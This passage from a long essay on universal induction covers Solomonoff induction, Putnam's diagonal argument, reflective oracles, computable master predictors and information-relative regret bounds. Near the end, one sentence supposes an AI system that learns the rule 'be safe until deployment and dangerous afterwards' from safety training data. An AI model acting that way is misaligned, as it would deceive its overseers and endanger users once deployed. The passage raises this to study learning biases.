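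One rule isn't enough. Suppose an adversary asks about 1/2, flips a coin for the answer, and then asks about the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold. Over 1,000 such questions, any rule that sees only the past makes 500 mistakes on average. But a specialist who knows the questions in advance can do much better. If the second question is about 3/4, for example, the threshold must be above 1/2, so the answer to the first question is "no".

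Even if the specialist knows only which 1,000 numbers will come up, it can limit itself to nine mistakes. The numbers divide the line into 1,001 intervals, and the specialist can predict the label that fits most of the intervals where the threshold might still be. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those remaining intervals.

Hanneke and Wang proved that a single rule learns a class of functions under every process exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree is an endless branching series of questions in which the adversary can choose either answer at each step and still agree with some function in the class. Repeatedly halving an interval produces one. For classes so rich that some processes are unlearnable, a single rule for all the learnable processes exists exactly when one fixed list of experts works for all of them. Good experts must also appear early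 enough in the list that the number the learner has to consider grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Schurz's theorem about growing pools of methods has the same limit. Hanneke and Wang's results also hold when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly, with regret in place of the average loss.

Hanneke and Wang have since studied learners that know the whole input sequence in advance and may have to choose from infinitely many labels. In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026), they found that classes fall into exactly three groups. For some classes, the learner can make only finitely many mistakes on each sequence. For others, including thresholds, the best possible number of mistakes grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. For the rest, no learner can guarantee that its share of mistakes tends to zero. They also determined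 which classes are learnable when the learner knows the random process that generates the inputs but not the inputs themselves.

### No deadline

None of these guarantees of universality limits how long the learner may take. If a universal learner is changed to answer "no" to every question for the first billion rounds, it is still universal, because it still settles on the truth afterwards, or its average loss still tends to zero. It meets the criterion despite the delay, even if a specialist was right from the first round, with good reasons. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to convergence as an aim of inquiry because it is compatible with any behaviour in the short run.

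One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to require the learner also to change its mind as rarely as possible. Suppose that emeralds are either all green, or green up to some unknown moment and blue afterwards. A learner that answers "all green" until a blue one appears changes its mind at most once. One that sees a green emerald and predicts an early switch to blue may have to change its mind twice, first when the emeralds stay green and again if they turn blue later. Track records alone could not provide this reason to prefer "all green" to Goodman's alternative. The argument assumes that emeralds change colour at most once, and with other sets of possibilities the same reasoning can favour a Goodman-style prediction.

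But a limit on how many times the learner changes its mind doesn't limit how long it takes to do so. If the millionth emerald is the first blue one, the learner that changes its mind only once holds the wrong generalisation for 999,999 emeralds. A mineralogist who knew of a chemical reason for the change in colour could have been right, and justified, before the first emerald appeared.

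## Competing with every computable predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a mixture of all computable predictors. Unlike the universal learners of formal learning theory, this mixture has a numerical limit on its total error. However, no program can calculate its predictions.

### A mixture over all programs

Suppose the data arrive as a sequence of bits, which can encode text, images or measurements. Solomonoff induction feeds a universal Turing machine with coin flips and treats them as a program. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so shorter programs are more likely. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes M(x) for the probability that the machine's output starts with the sequence x:

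M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

After seeing x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x).

For example, suppose that the data so far is a thousand 1s and that only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints a thousand 1s followed by 0s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 1 with a probability of about 0.999. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

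Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average of predictors, in which a predictor ρ has weight 2^(−K(ρ)). Here K(ρ), the description length of ρ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. It follows that for every sequence x,

M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x).

This property is called multiplicative dominance. The constant c depends on the programming language but not on the rival or the data, and the bounds below omit it. M's regret under log loss is at most K(ρ) bits, by the same steps as for a finite pool of experts. Its regret against a rival with a 1,000-bit description never exceeds 1,000 bits, even after a trillion rounds.

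Dominance holds even for data that no program could generate. Sterkenburg uses this to separate the assumption that nature is computable from the assumption that methods of prediction are. We may have no reason to believe the first, but any method that people can follow is plausibly a program, and dominance applies to every such method.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a biased coin whose probability of heads is a number no program can calculate. Laplace's rule of succession estimates this probability as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), and the estimate converges on the true value. The rule is a short program, so M loses at most a few more bits than the rule does.

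### How many errors the bound allows

If a computable source μ generates the data, dominance also limits how far M's probabilities can be from the true ones. In each round, M's expected extra loss compared with μ, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between their probabilities. The total extra loss is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural logarithms. Dividing by two gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

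expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Since the total is finite however long the sequence is, the errors must shrink towards zero, except on sequences that together have probability zero.

For a source with a description of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. An error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the bound allows about 34,650 such errors. A forecaster who made one prediction a day could be wrong by more than 0.1 every day for over 94 years without exceeding it. The bound could instead allow up to 1,386 errors larger than 0.5, and it doesn't limit when any of these errors occur.

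The limit is tighter for a source with no randomness. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the probabilities that M gives to wrong bits then add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 693 in this example. M can therefore give a wrong bit a probability above 0.1 at most 6,931 times.

M can learn quickly even when the bound on its total error is large. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that repeats one image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound is huge because M can't predict the image the first time. After one complete copy, the remaining error depends on how many bits it takes to describe the source given the data already seen. Few are needed here, because "repeat the image" is a short instruction. But if the source later switches to a different complicated pattern, the past data do little to shorten the description of the new pattern, and M may make many more errors.

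M also gives a 0 more probability after a million 1s than after 982,093 of them, because "switch after a million" takes fewer bits to write. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd behaviour as reasonable caution, since simple numbers are more likely to be significant. They add that the probability is almost negligible in both cases.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula that defines how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam took Carnap's goal to imply that a "cleverest possible" learning machine could exist.

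The proof starts with an arbitrary computable predictor and constructs a sequence to defeat it. An adversary calculates the predictor's probabilities for the first bit and picks a value with a probability of at most 0.5. It then shows the predictor this bit, chooses the second bit in the same way, and continues for ever.

The table shows what happens to Laplace's rule if the adversary picks 0 whenever the two bits are equally likely.

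| Round | Probability the rule gives to 1 | Adversary's bit | Rule's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The sequence keeps alternating between 0 and 1, and the rule never learns the pattern. It loses at least one bit in every round, so its total loss after n rounds is at least n bits.

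For any computable predictor, the adversary's sequence is also computable, because each step only requires running the predictor and comparing two numbers. A rival that computes the sequence can therefore give each correct bit a probability of 1 and have zero loss. The predictor's regret against this rival is at least n bits after n rounds. A universal predictor's regret would have to stay below a fixed number, so no computable predictor is universal.

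A program can sometimes only approximate a probability, so it can't always tell whether the probability is exactly 0.5. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) has the adversary calculate each probability to within 1/6 and pick the bit that looks less likely, so the predictor gives less than 2/3 to the actual bit in every round. If the adversary instead calculates the probability in round t to within 2^(−(t+1)), the predictor's total loss after n rounds is at least n − 1.3 bits.

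Improving the predictor doesn't help. We could add the rival to the predictor's pool of experts, but the enlarged predictor would have a diagonal sequence of its own. A new rival could predict that sequence using only a copy of the enlarged predictor and a few more lines of code.

Carnap replied that a method needs to learn only laws in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. He thought no physicist would seriously consider a law such as Putnam's example, in which red appears at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Putnam answered that scientists could discover such a law if it held, so an adequate theory of their reasoning has to allow for it. Laplace's rule fails even under Carnap's restriction, because it cannot learn a simple alternating sequence, in which each bit depends only on the previous one. But a computable mixture can learn all the laws Carnap had in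 mind, and the diagonal sequence constructed to defeat it does not follow any of them.

Putnam preferred a method that relies on people to propose hypotheses. It always uses the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, so it eventually settles on the true one if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that this method has no advantage over Carnap's. A mixture could also take in new hypotheses as people propose them. If a program generates the proposals instead, it will always miss some computable patterns.

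### Programs that may never answer

The diagonal argument requires a predictor that always finishes its calculation. Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, also includes programs that may run for ever without printing another bit. This larger class is easier to handle because a program can list all programs but can't list exactly those that always finish.

If a program might stop printing, the probabilities that its next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. For example, it might print 0 with probability 1/2, print 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise print nothing more. An assignment of probabilities that allows for this shortfall is called a semimeasure. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program can produce estimates of each probability that never decrease and that converge to the true value, even if there is no way to tell how far the estimates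 still have to rise.

M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which means we can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever its output starts with x. Levin proved that M dominates every other lower semicomputable semimeasure. M is therefore a universal member of its own class, which Putnam had shown to be impossible for computable predictors. Hutter compared seven classes, ranging from computable measures to limit computable semimeasures, and only the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a member that dominates all the others.

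Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails for predictions. A prediction is one value of M divided by another. The estimates of both values can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the estimates of M(x followed by 1) and M(x) start at 0.1 and 0.2, so the estimated prediction is 0.5. If the second estimate rises to 0.4, the prediction falls to 0.25, and if the first then rises to 0.3, the prediction rises to 0.75. M's predictions are therefore limit computable, meaning that successive guesses approach them but nobody can tell when a guess is close.

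Sterkenburg also proves that no cleverer procedure could approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. An adversary writes 1s until the procedure shows that M gives another 1 a probability above 0.5. This must happen eventually, because M learns every computable sequence, including an endless run of 1s. The adversary then writes a 0 and repeats the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but M never learns it, because M gives 1 a probability above 0.5 just before every 0. This is a contradiction.

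Putnam's argument applies again if we admit all limit computable predictors as rivals. An adversary with an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop can calculate the probabilities of any limit computable predictor and construct its diagonal sequence. That sequence is limit computable, so the predictor loses to a member of its own class. The same argument works at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

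The gap also matters to anyone who tries to use M, because a forecaster eventually has to stop improving an estimate and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the announced predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. If no program could make that decision, nobody has explained how to carry out the method.

### An ideal that nobody can run

Defenders reply that an ideal does not have to be computable, and Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect play in chess. A program could find perfect moves by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish this search, but in 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching only part of the way. Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between a calculation that would take too long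 and one that is impossible, although they accept that useful approximations may be easier to find for a calculation that would only take too long.

Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate M rules out almost nothing. For any computable predictor, even one that always gives 0.5, we can choose a programming language and a time limit under which it counts as an approximation of M. And because every approximation is computable, none can learn every computable pattern, as M can.

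The comparison with chess is also weaker than it looks. Perfect play is known for positions with few pieces, so we can count a chess program's mistakes there, but nobody can measure in the same way how far an approximation is from M. A mixture over all programs of up to 20 bits, each with a minute to run, does have a regret bound against those programs, but the bound comes from the theorem about experts and would hold whether or not the mixture resembled M.

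### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem. With an oracle that determines which programs stop, M's predictions become computable. But other programs can use the oracle too, and the predictions of the best mixture over these stronger programs are again only limit computable, even with the oracle.

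A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, after a given history of bits, will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. If a program might never output a bit, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 and 1 in some consistent way, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to 1.

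The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer "no" and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering "yes" half the time.

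With a fixed reflective oracle, the class of all programs that use it contains a predictor that multiplicatively dominates every member, and the oracle is enough to calculate its predictions. Putnam's adversary can also use the oracle to output whichever bit this predictor considers less likely. But the adversary then belongs to the predictor's class, so the bound on squared error applies. The predictor is wrong by more than 0.5 whenever its probability differs from 1/2. For an adversary with a 1,000-bit description, this happens at most about 1,386 times on average. In nearly all other rounds, the adversary's bit is close to a fair coin flip, so no rival in the class can predict it much better.

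The class also contains any rule that a program can calculate from the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum uses this to prove that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. Suppose bits to which the predictor gives a probability of about 0.7 turn out to be 1 only 60 per cent of the time. A rival could copy the predictor but replace 0.7 with 0.6, gaining about 0.033 bits in each such round. If this correction takes 100 bits to describe, the rival's lead would exceed the limit set by dominance after about 3,100 of these rounds. The error therefore can't persist, and no rival in the class can keep winning bets by exploiting it.

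The drawback is that no program can act as a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle can be limit computable, but a forecaster that approximates one still has the same problem of deciding when to stop improving an estimate. The guarantee also covers only rivals that use the same oracle. A rival with a device that determines which programs stop could calculate all the predictor's forecasts and defeat it with Putnam's original sequence. Reflective oracles therefore show that a predictor can be the best in a class that includes it without contradiction, but they do not provide a predictor that anyone could run.

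### Smaller classes with a computable master

A computable predictor can compete with a whole class if a program can list the members and every member always finishes its calculation. Leshem constructs such a predictor, which he calls a master. But for many natural classes, the master can't itself be a member.

A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of memory states. Each state has a prediction, and the next state depends only on the current state and the latest bit. Suppose an adversary always outputs the opposite of what a 10-state predictor predicts. The adversary can generate its sequence by tracking those 10 states, so another 10-state predictor can track them too and predict every bit correctly. So no 10-state predictor can compete with all the others.

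Exponential weights can compete with all predictors of this kind that have 10 states. There are about 10²³ of them, but the regret bound depends on that number only through its logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, the master makes at most about 515 more errors in expectation than the best of them, or 0.05 a round. However, it has to keep track of a weight for each of the 10²³ predictors.

Finite-state predictors also miss patterns that are easy to program. Suppose a source writes the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a row, then flips each bit with probability 0.1. Leshem proves that every finite-state predictor is wrong about half the time on this sequence in the long run. A predictor that follows the counting rule is wrong only a tenth of the time.

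Leshem's main result covers a much larger class, the primitive-recursive predictors. Roughly, these are programs that set the number of repetitions of each loop before starting it, so they always finish. The class includes all finite-state predictors and many practical methods, such as Prediction by Partial Matching, a technique for compressing text.

The master is a version of exponential weights that adds predictors gradually from a numbered list. Counting from zero, predictor e joins at round 2^e − 1 with a starting weight of 1/((e+1)(e+2)). For the rounds before it joined, the master gives it the same losses as its own. The learning rate falls by a factor of √2 each time a new predictor joins, but the predictors already in the pool keep their records. After N rounds, the master's expected number of errors exceeds that of predictor e by at most

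2^e + C × √N × (1 + ln(e + 2)),

where C is a constant. The regret per round therefore shrinks to zero against every predictor on the list, whatever the data are. For predictor 10 and a million rounds, Leshem's more detailed version of the bound gives about 4,860 extra errors, or half a per cent of the rounds.

The term 2^e is a serious drawback. Predictor 40 joins after about 1.1 trillion rounds, or 35,000 years at one round a second. If the list is in order of program length, a predictor with a description of 1,000 bits could be near position 2^1,000, so the master would not use it until about round 2^(2^1,000). M's regret against the same predictor is at most about 1,000 bits. Adding predictors faster would shorten the delay, but the master would have to run more programs in each round.

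At round one million, the master runs only 20 programs, but there is no practical limit on how long each one takes. Leshem presents the result as a proof of what is computable and doesn't claim efficiency. The master can't be primitive recursive, because its diagonal sequence would then be primitive recursive too, and some predictor on the list would predict it perfectly. Therefore no primitive-recursive function bounds the master's running time.

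### Universal learning under time limits

A practical class would limit how long its members can run. Suppose it contains every predictor that takes at most a million steps a round. An adversary can defeat a master by running it just once and making one comparison each round, so a master that took 900,000 steps would lose to a member of the class. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out a master that takes slightly more than a million steps, but a mixture needs far more because it runs every member. There are about a million programs of exactly 20 bits, so running just these could take a trillion steps a round.

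The overhead can be much smaller if the data are independent examples from a fixed source, because no adversary can then adapt the data to the learner. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) describes a learner that takes n examples and runs the first log n machines in a list of all Turing machines. It gives each machine 99 per cent of the examples and a time limit T(n), then uses the remaining examples to choose the best result. The total time is T(n) times a factor that grows only logarithmically.

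Suppose some learning method runs within the time limit and its error falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α below 1/2. The universal learner's error eventually falls at the same rate and is almost as small. If α is 1/4, for example, learning from 99 per cent of the data instead of all of it raises the error by only 0.25 per cent.

This comes close to a universal agent that is only slightly more powerful than the specialists it has to match. But if the logarithm is base 2, the agent can try only about 20 machines with a million examples. It reaches the 100th machine on the list only after about 10³⁰ examples, so the guarantee is weak for any realistic amount of data.

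Levin found a universal search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits about 2^(−l) of the total time. If that program finds a solution and confirms it in t steps, the whole search takes about 2^l × t steps. For a 30-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a trillion steps. *The New AI* notes that Hutter later extended the idea to all well-defined problems, but that constant factors or added running time can make either method infeasible.

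Checking also removes the problem of lucky guesses. The search can verify a formal proof no matter how the program that prints it came to contain it, whereas a program that prints only "P ≠ NP" gives the search nothing to check.

Experience can reduce the factor of 2^l. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that shortening the description of a solution by Δ bits makes a universal search find it 2^Δ times faster. If an agent has learned enough from earlier problems to describe a solution in 20 bits instead of 40, its search is about a million times faster. The experience only saves time, since the search would eventually have succeeded without it.

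## What a specialist knows before the data arrive

Solomonoff induction can fall behind a rival by the number of bits needed to describe the rival, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. A rival with a long description may stay far ahead, because its code can contain facts about the data before the first bit arrives. Whether a universal agent should have matched that rival depends on what the code contained and how it got there.

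### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner that starts with no preference among the possibilities never learns anything about unseen cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that assign each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Suppose we have seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0). The 16 unseen values could be anything in the range, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. For each possible value of f(0), exactly 19^15 of these functions (about 15 quintillion) have that value.

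If a function assigns one of k values to each of n points, and we have seen its values at m of them, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen point, k^(n−m−1) of them take each value. This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all the functions still gives each possible value of f(0) a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data. It loses about 4.25 bits on each new point, or 68 bits on the remaining 16. A specialist that is certain of f(x) = x loses nothing if it is right and infinitely many bits if it is wrong. The regret bounds for mixtures of experts still hold, but on most of the 288 quintillion functions, no expert in a short list does well either.

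The data fit f(x) = x, which most people would guess, but they also fit x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and this function gives f(0) = 9. The standard advice is to choose from a small class of functions, since a large class is likely to contain one that fits by accident. But there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the second candidate, so size gives no reason to prefer the first class. Preferring low powers of x does not work in general either. For example, it fails badly for the function that rounds x down to a multiple of 10, which is also simple.

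### Learning from past problems

Past problems are informative only to a learner that already has some bias about how problems are related. This follows from applying the same counting argument to sequences of problems. There are 19^19 functions of this kind, so we can number them and treat the next problem as one question with 19^19 possible answers. Each answer fits equally many continuations of the sequence, even if f(x) = x was the answer to a thousand earlier problems.

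Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function. Every day the creatures face one input, and only those whose output equals the input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, 1 creature in 6,859 is still alive after three days. Selection has not made these survivors any better at handling new inputs, so only 1 in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day.

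The result changes if the initial population has even a slight bias. Suppose that one creature in a thousand starts with f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all the functions. After three days, the creatures with f(x) = x make up about 87 per cent of the survivors, and about 88 per cent of all survivors live through the fourth day. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real evolution started with this kind of bias, because molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones.

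### How the programming language sets the constant

Solomonoff induction is biased towards short programs, but which programs are short depends on the language. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter describe this dependence exactly in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011). A universal machine reads a codeword that identifies another machine, then runs that machine on the remaining bits. A codeword of l bits gives the identified machine a weight of 2^(−l) in the mixture, so the regret against it is at most l bits.

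Conversely, they proved that any mixture that gives every member of the class a positive weight corresponds to some universal machine, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below. Choosing a language therefore amounts to choosing the experts' starting weights.

Suppose that in one language f(x) = x takes 20 bits to write and the function with f(0) = 9 takes 40. If we ignore all other programs, the learner assigns 0 about a million times the probability of 9. In another language the lengths could be swapped, and the ratio would be reversed. All of Solomonoff's guarantees hold for both learners. In a third language, f(x) = x might take 100 bits. The regret bound would then be useless for this problem, because a learner that assigned equal probabilities to all the values would lose only about 81 bits over all 19 points.

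The usual defence, that any universal language can translate any other, assumes that we choose the languages before the sequence. If the translator takes 500 bits, description lengths in the two languages never differ by more than about 500 bits, which is negligible for a sequence of a billion bits. But if we start with a short sequence, we can invent one language with a one-bit command that prints it and another in which every program that prints it is enormously long. Sterkenburg notes that the gap can be "literally anything". He also reports that for any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

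Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety. If we train an AI system on safe responses, the training data fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe until deployment and dangerous afterwards" equally well. Which rule is simpler depends on the language we use to state them, and a language could have a single word for the second rule.

### Learning the language from a dataset

The learner could keep several languages and learn which one suits the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a learner that starts with a weight for every universal machine and updates the weights on a dataset of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. Suppose two languages start with equal weights, and one gives each document 1,024 times as much probability as the other. After two documents, the odds in favour of the better language are about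 a million to one.

If the machine that generated the dataset has a starting weight of w, the learner's total log loss exceeds that machine's by less than −log₂ w bits. With a weight of 2^(−100), the bound is 100 bits for the whole dataset, or 0.0001 bits per document for a million documents. A learner that used the worse language and restarted on each document could lose an extra 10 bits per document. Ordinary Solomonoff induction could read all the documents as one long sequence, but it might then learn patterns in their order, for example if someone had sorted them.

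Young's method gives a better account of learning from a set of documents, but someone still has to choose the starting weights for the machines, and that choice introduces a bias. Young proved that his method and ordinary Solomonoff induction define the same class of predictors, so the choice of weights replaces the choice of language.

### Giving the learner all the background information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the bias according to what is accessible, drawing on Schurz's argument that a learner only has to compete with methods it could use. A person could propose f(x) = x before seeing any data, but nobody could single out x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) until all three examples had appeared.

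Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy of *Hamlet*, but someone with no copy may need a compressed version of the whole text. Accessibility therefore depends on what the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point.

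Formally, the universal machine has a second input, q, that contains all the background information, which could include everything on a computer's disks and a copy of the web. The learner's probability for a sequence x, written M^q(x), is the probability that the machine's output starts with x when its program is a series of coin flips and the machine can look things up in q. If q includes an interpreter for a better language, a program can use that language by giving the interpreter's address.

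More data does not always make more information accessible. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. One of those books has next year's news, but directions to it would be about as long as the book itself.

### What a rival's code is worth

Let p be the code of a rival predictor. The information that p holds about the data x beyond q is the number of bits that M^q would save on x if it could also read p:

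I(p : x) = (loss of M^q on x) − (loss on x of the same learner with access to both p and q).

The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues states that for every sequence x,

regret of M^q against the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

The constant depends only on the basic universal machine. The bound holds because a learner that can read p could run it, so its loss is at most a constant more than the rival's. By definition, M^q loses I(p : x) bits more than that learner.

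This bound can be much smaller than the one based on description length. Suppose a rival's code consists of a million random bits, only 1,000 of which relate to the data. The old bound is about a million bits, but the new one is about 1,000.

A second theorem limits how much information anyone can put into p. Suppose an engineer writes r bits of new code that produces p from q and some coin flips. Then, on average, p holds at most r bits of information about x, plus a constant, and the chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k). For example, if a 2,000-bit script trains a neural network on data in q, the network's average lead over M^q is at most about 2,000 bits, however many weights the network has.

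These results apply only to log loss. If the learner has to answer yes or no, Putnam's adversary can make M^q wrong every time, while a rule that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time. Such a rule contains almost no information about the data, so the bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no program could produce the adversary's sequence from q, and suggest that a modified bound may hold.

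### A specialist with random answers in its code

The theorem discounts a specialist's lucky guesses. Suppose n yes-or-no questions have answers that follow no pattern a program could find using q. M^q then loses about n bits. A specialist has n random answers written into its code and is certain of each, so it loses nothing if they are all right. In that case its code holds about n bits of information about the data, because a learner that could read the code would lose only a constant number of bits. The theorem therefore allows M^q to fall n bits behind.

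Coin flips produce a fully correct list of answers to 100 questions with probability 2^(−100). A typical list has about 50 correct answers, and reading it does not help the learner. A specialist that assigns probability 0.9 to each answer on such a list loses about 174 bits, compared with about 100 for M^q.

A list with 60 correct answers is only slightly useful. If the specialist gives every answer on the list the same probability, the best choice is 0.6. With that choice the specialist loses about 97.1 bits, a lead of only 2.9 bits. So under the theorem, the less probable a specialist's luck, the more information it counts as having.

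However, a specialist that copied the answers from a leaked answer sheet could have the same code, and the theorem would apply to it equally. I(p : x) measures how much information is in the code, not whether the specialist was justified in relying on it. The second theorem can help tell the two cases apart. If somebody wrote the code using only q and coin flips, a lead of 100 bits is almost impossible, so such a lead suggests the specialist had a source outside q.

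We could also add the specialist's list to q. If a 20-bit instruction can retrieve it, the regret is at most about 20 bits even if all 100 answers are right. But adding every possible list would not help, because specifying the right list takes as many bits as writing out the answers.

### Advantages that come from computing

M^q has unlimited computing time, so the theorem counts only information that cannot be computed from q. For example, a specialist's code might contain the length of the shortest round trip through the Swedish places. If q contains the distances, a short program can compute that length, so storing it adds almost no information. A real agent with an hour to answer could not repeat the decades of computing that the proof took, and would do worse than the specialist.

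We also cannot use the theorem to test for luck here, because a program that guessed the correct length would have as little information beyond q as one that had worked it out. To distinguish them, we need a standard for agents with limited time, as we do for questions about unproved mathematics.

Ebtekar and colleagues say that they leave computing time aside. They argue that people in 1960 knew enough, in principle, to derive much of modern machine learning code, and that with unlimited computation "perhaps even Plato" could have found the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But nobody in 1960 could have derived the data that later telescopes collected, or unpredictable changes in culture and politics. Their theorem does not require a learner with only the knowledge of 1960 to compete with specialists that have such data.

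Unlimited computing time provides a partial answer to the version of Putnam's argument that uses limit computable rivals. Such a rival could approximate M^q's predictions for a very long time and then output the less likely bit. But if it stops at a particular time, it is an ordinary program with a time limit in its code, so the theorem applies. To gain k bits from the time limit, the rival has to run for about as long as the longest-running k-bit program that eventually stops. That time grows faster than any computable function of k. The longest run of a five-state Turing machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. One known six-state machine runs for a number of steps too large to write out in ordinary notation before stopping.

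### Who fixes the background information

An engineer, not the learner, decides what information q contains. She can include everything she has, but she cannot create new information about the data. If she leaves out something that a specialist knows, the theorem does not require the learner to match that specialist. For example, a political forecaster may have interviewed legislators and kept the notes private. Her forecast is justified, but the bound does not distinguish her advantage from a lucky guess. A universal agent that has to match her needs her notes in q.

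The arrangement of q also matters. An item near the beginning has a short address, while one of a billion items in no particular order needs an address of about 30 bits. If the engineer put the function with f(0) = 9 at the front, the learner might prefer it to f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues recognise that the placement of books in a library can privilege some of them. So the proposal makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the engineer still has some freedom in organising the information.

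She also has to decide whether past observations belong in q or in the sequence the learner predicts. After predicting a million 0s, the learner will be almost certain that the next bit is 0. But if those 0s are in q and the learner starts afresh, it has to give a 1 a substantial probability, because it is now competing with experts judged only on the new data, and one of them might always predict 1. Starting afresh gives a separate bound for each new task, but the bound on total regret is then multiplied by the number of tasks. To minimise total loss, the learner should treat everything as one long sequence.

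### Objections and replies

Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction succeeds. We get the same class of predictors if we generate the machine's program by flipping a biased coin instead of a fair one, even though a program's weight then depends on more than its length. Multiplicative dominance guarantees learning, and it holds with either coin. He adds that this guarantee gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, and that an argument for a "most natural" machine would look much like an argument for a particular bias.

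Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity means little until we say what it is relative to. They do not try to identify a natural language, because q can contain every language people use. This seems to be an improvement. Nobody could have used the inaccessible methods, so we can justify favouring accessible ones without claiming that the world is simple.

Another objection is that the bound for data from a computable source grows with the length of the source's description. Even with q, that description may be enormous, because much of the world isn't in q until we observe it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this guarantee weak and rely instead on their bound comparing M^q with rival predictors. They can't be sure that M^q will predict well, but they argue that no predictor we could realistically build would do much better.

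Sterkenburg summarises a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth has raised for defenders of Solomonoff induction. When critics object that nobody can run it, defenders recommend a computable approximation. They answer the objection that its predictions depend on the language by saying that the different versions almost surely converge if a computable source generates the data. But two computable approximations need not converge even then, so defenders can't give both replies at once.

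Using q answers the complaint about language without relying on convergence, so it avoids part of the dilemma. But M^q is still incomputable, so two engineers could start with the same q, stop the calculation at different points and get different predictions. They could not use the theorem to decide which to prefer. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that general AI systems could aim for the regret bound when they have far more computing power than the expert they are compared with. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to study the biases of actual learning methods and the kinds of data that suit them.

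## Specialists who answer only some questions

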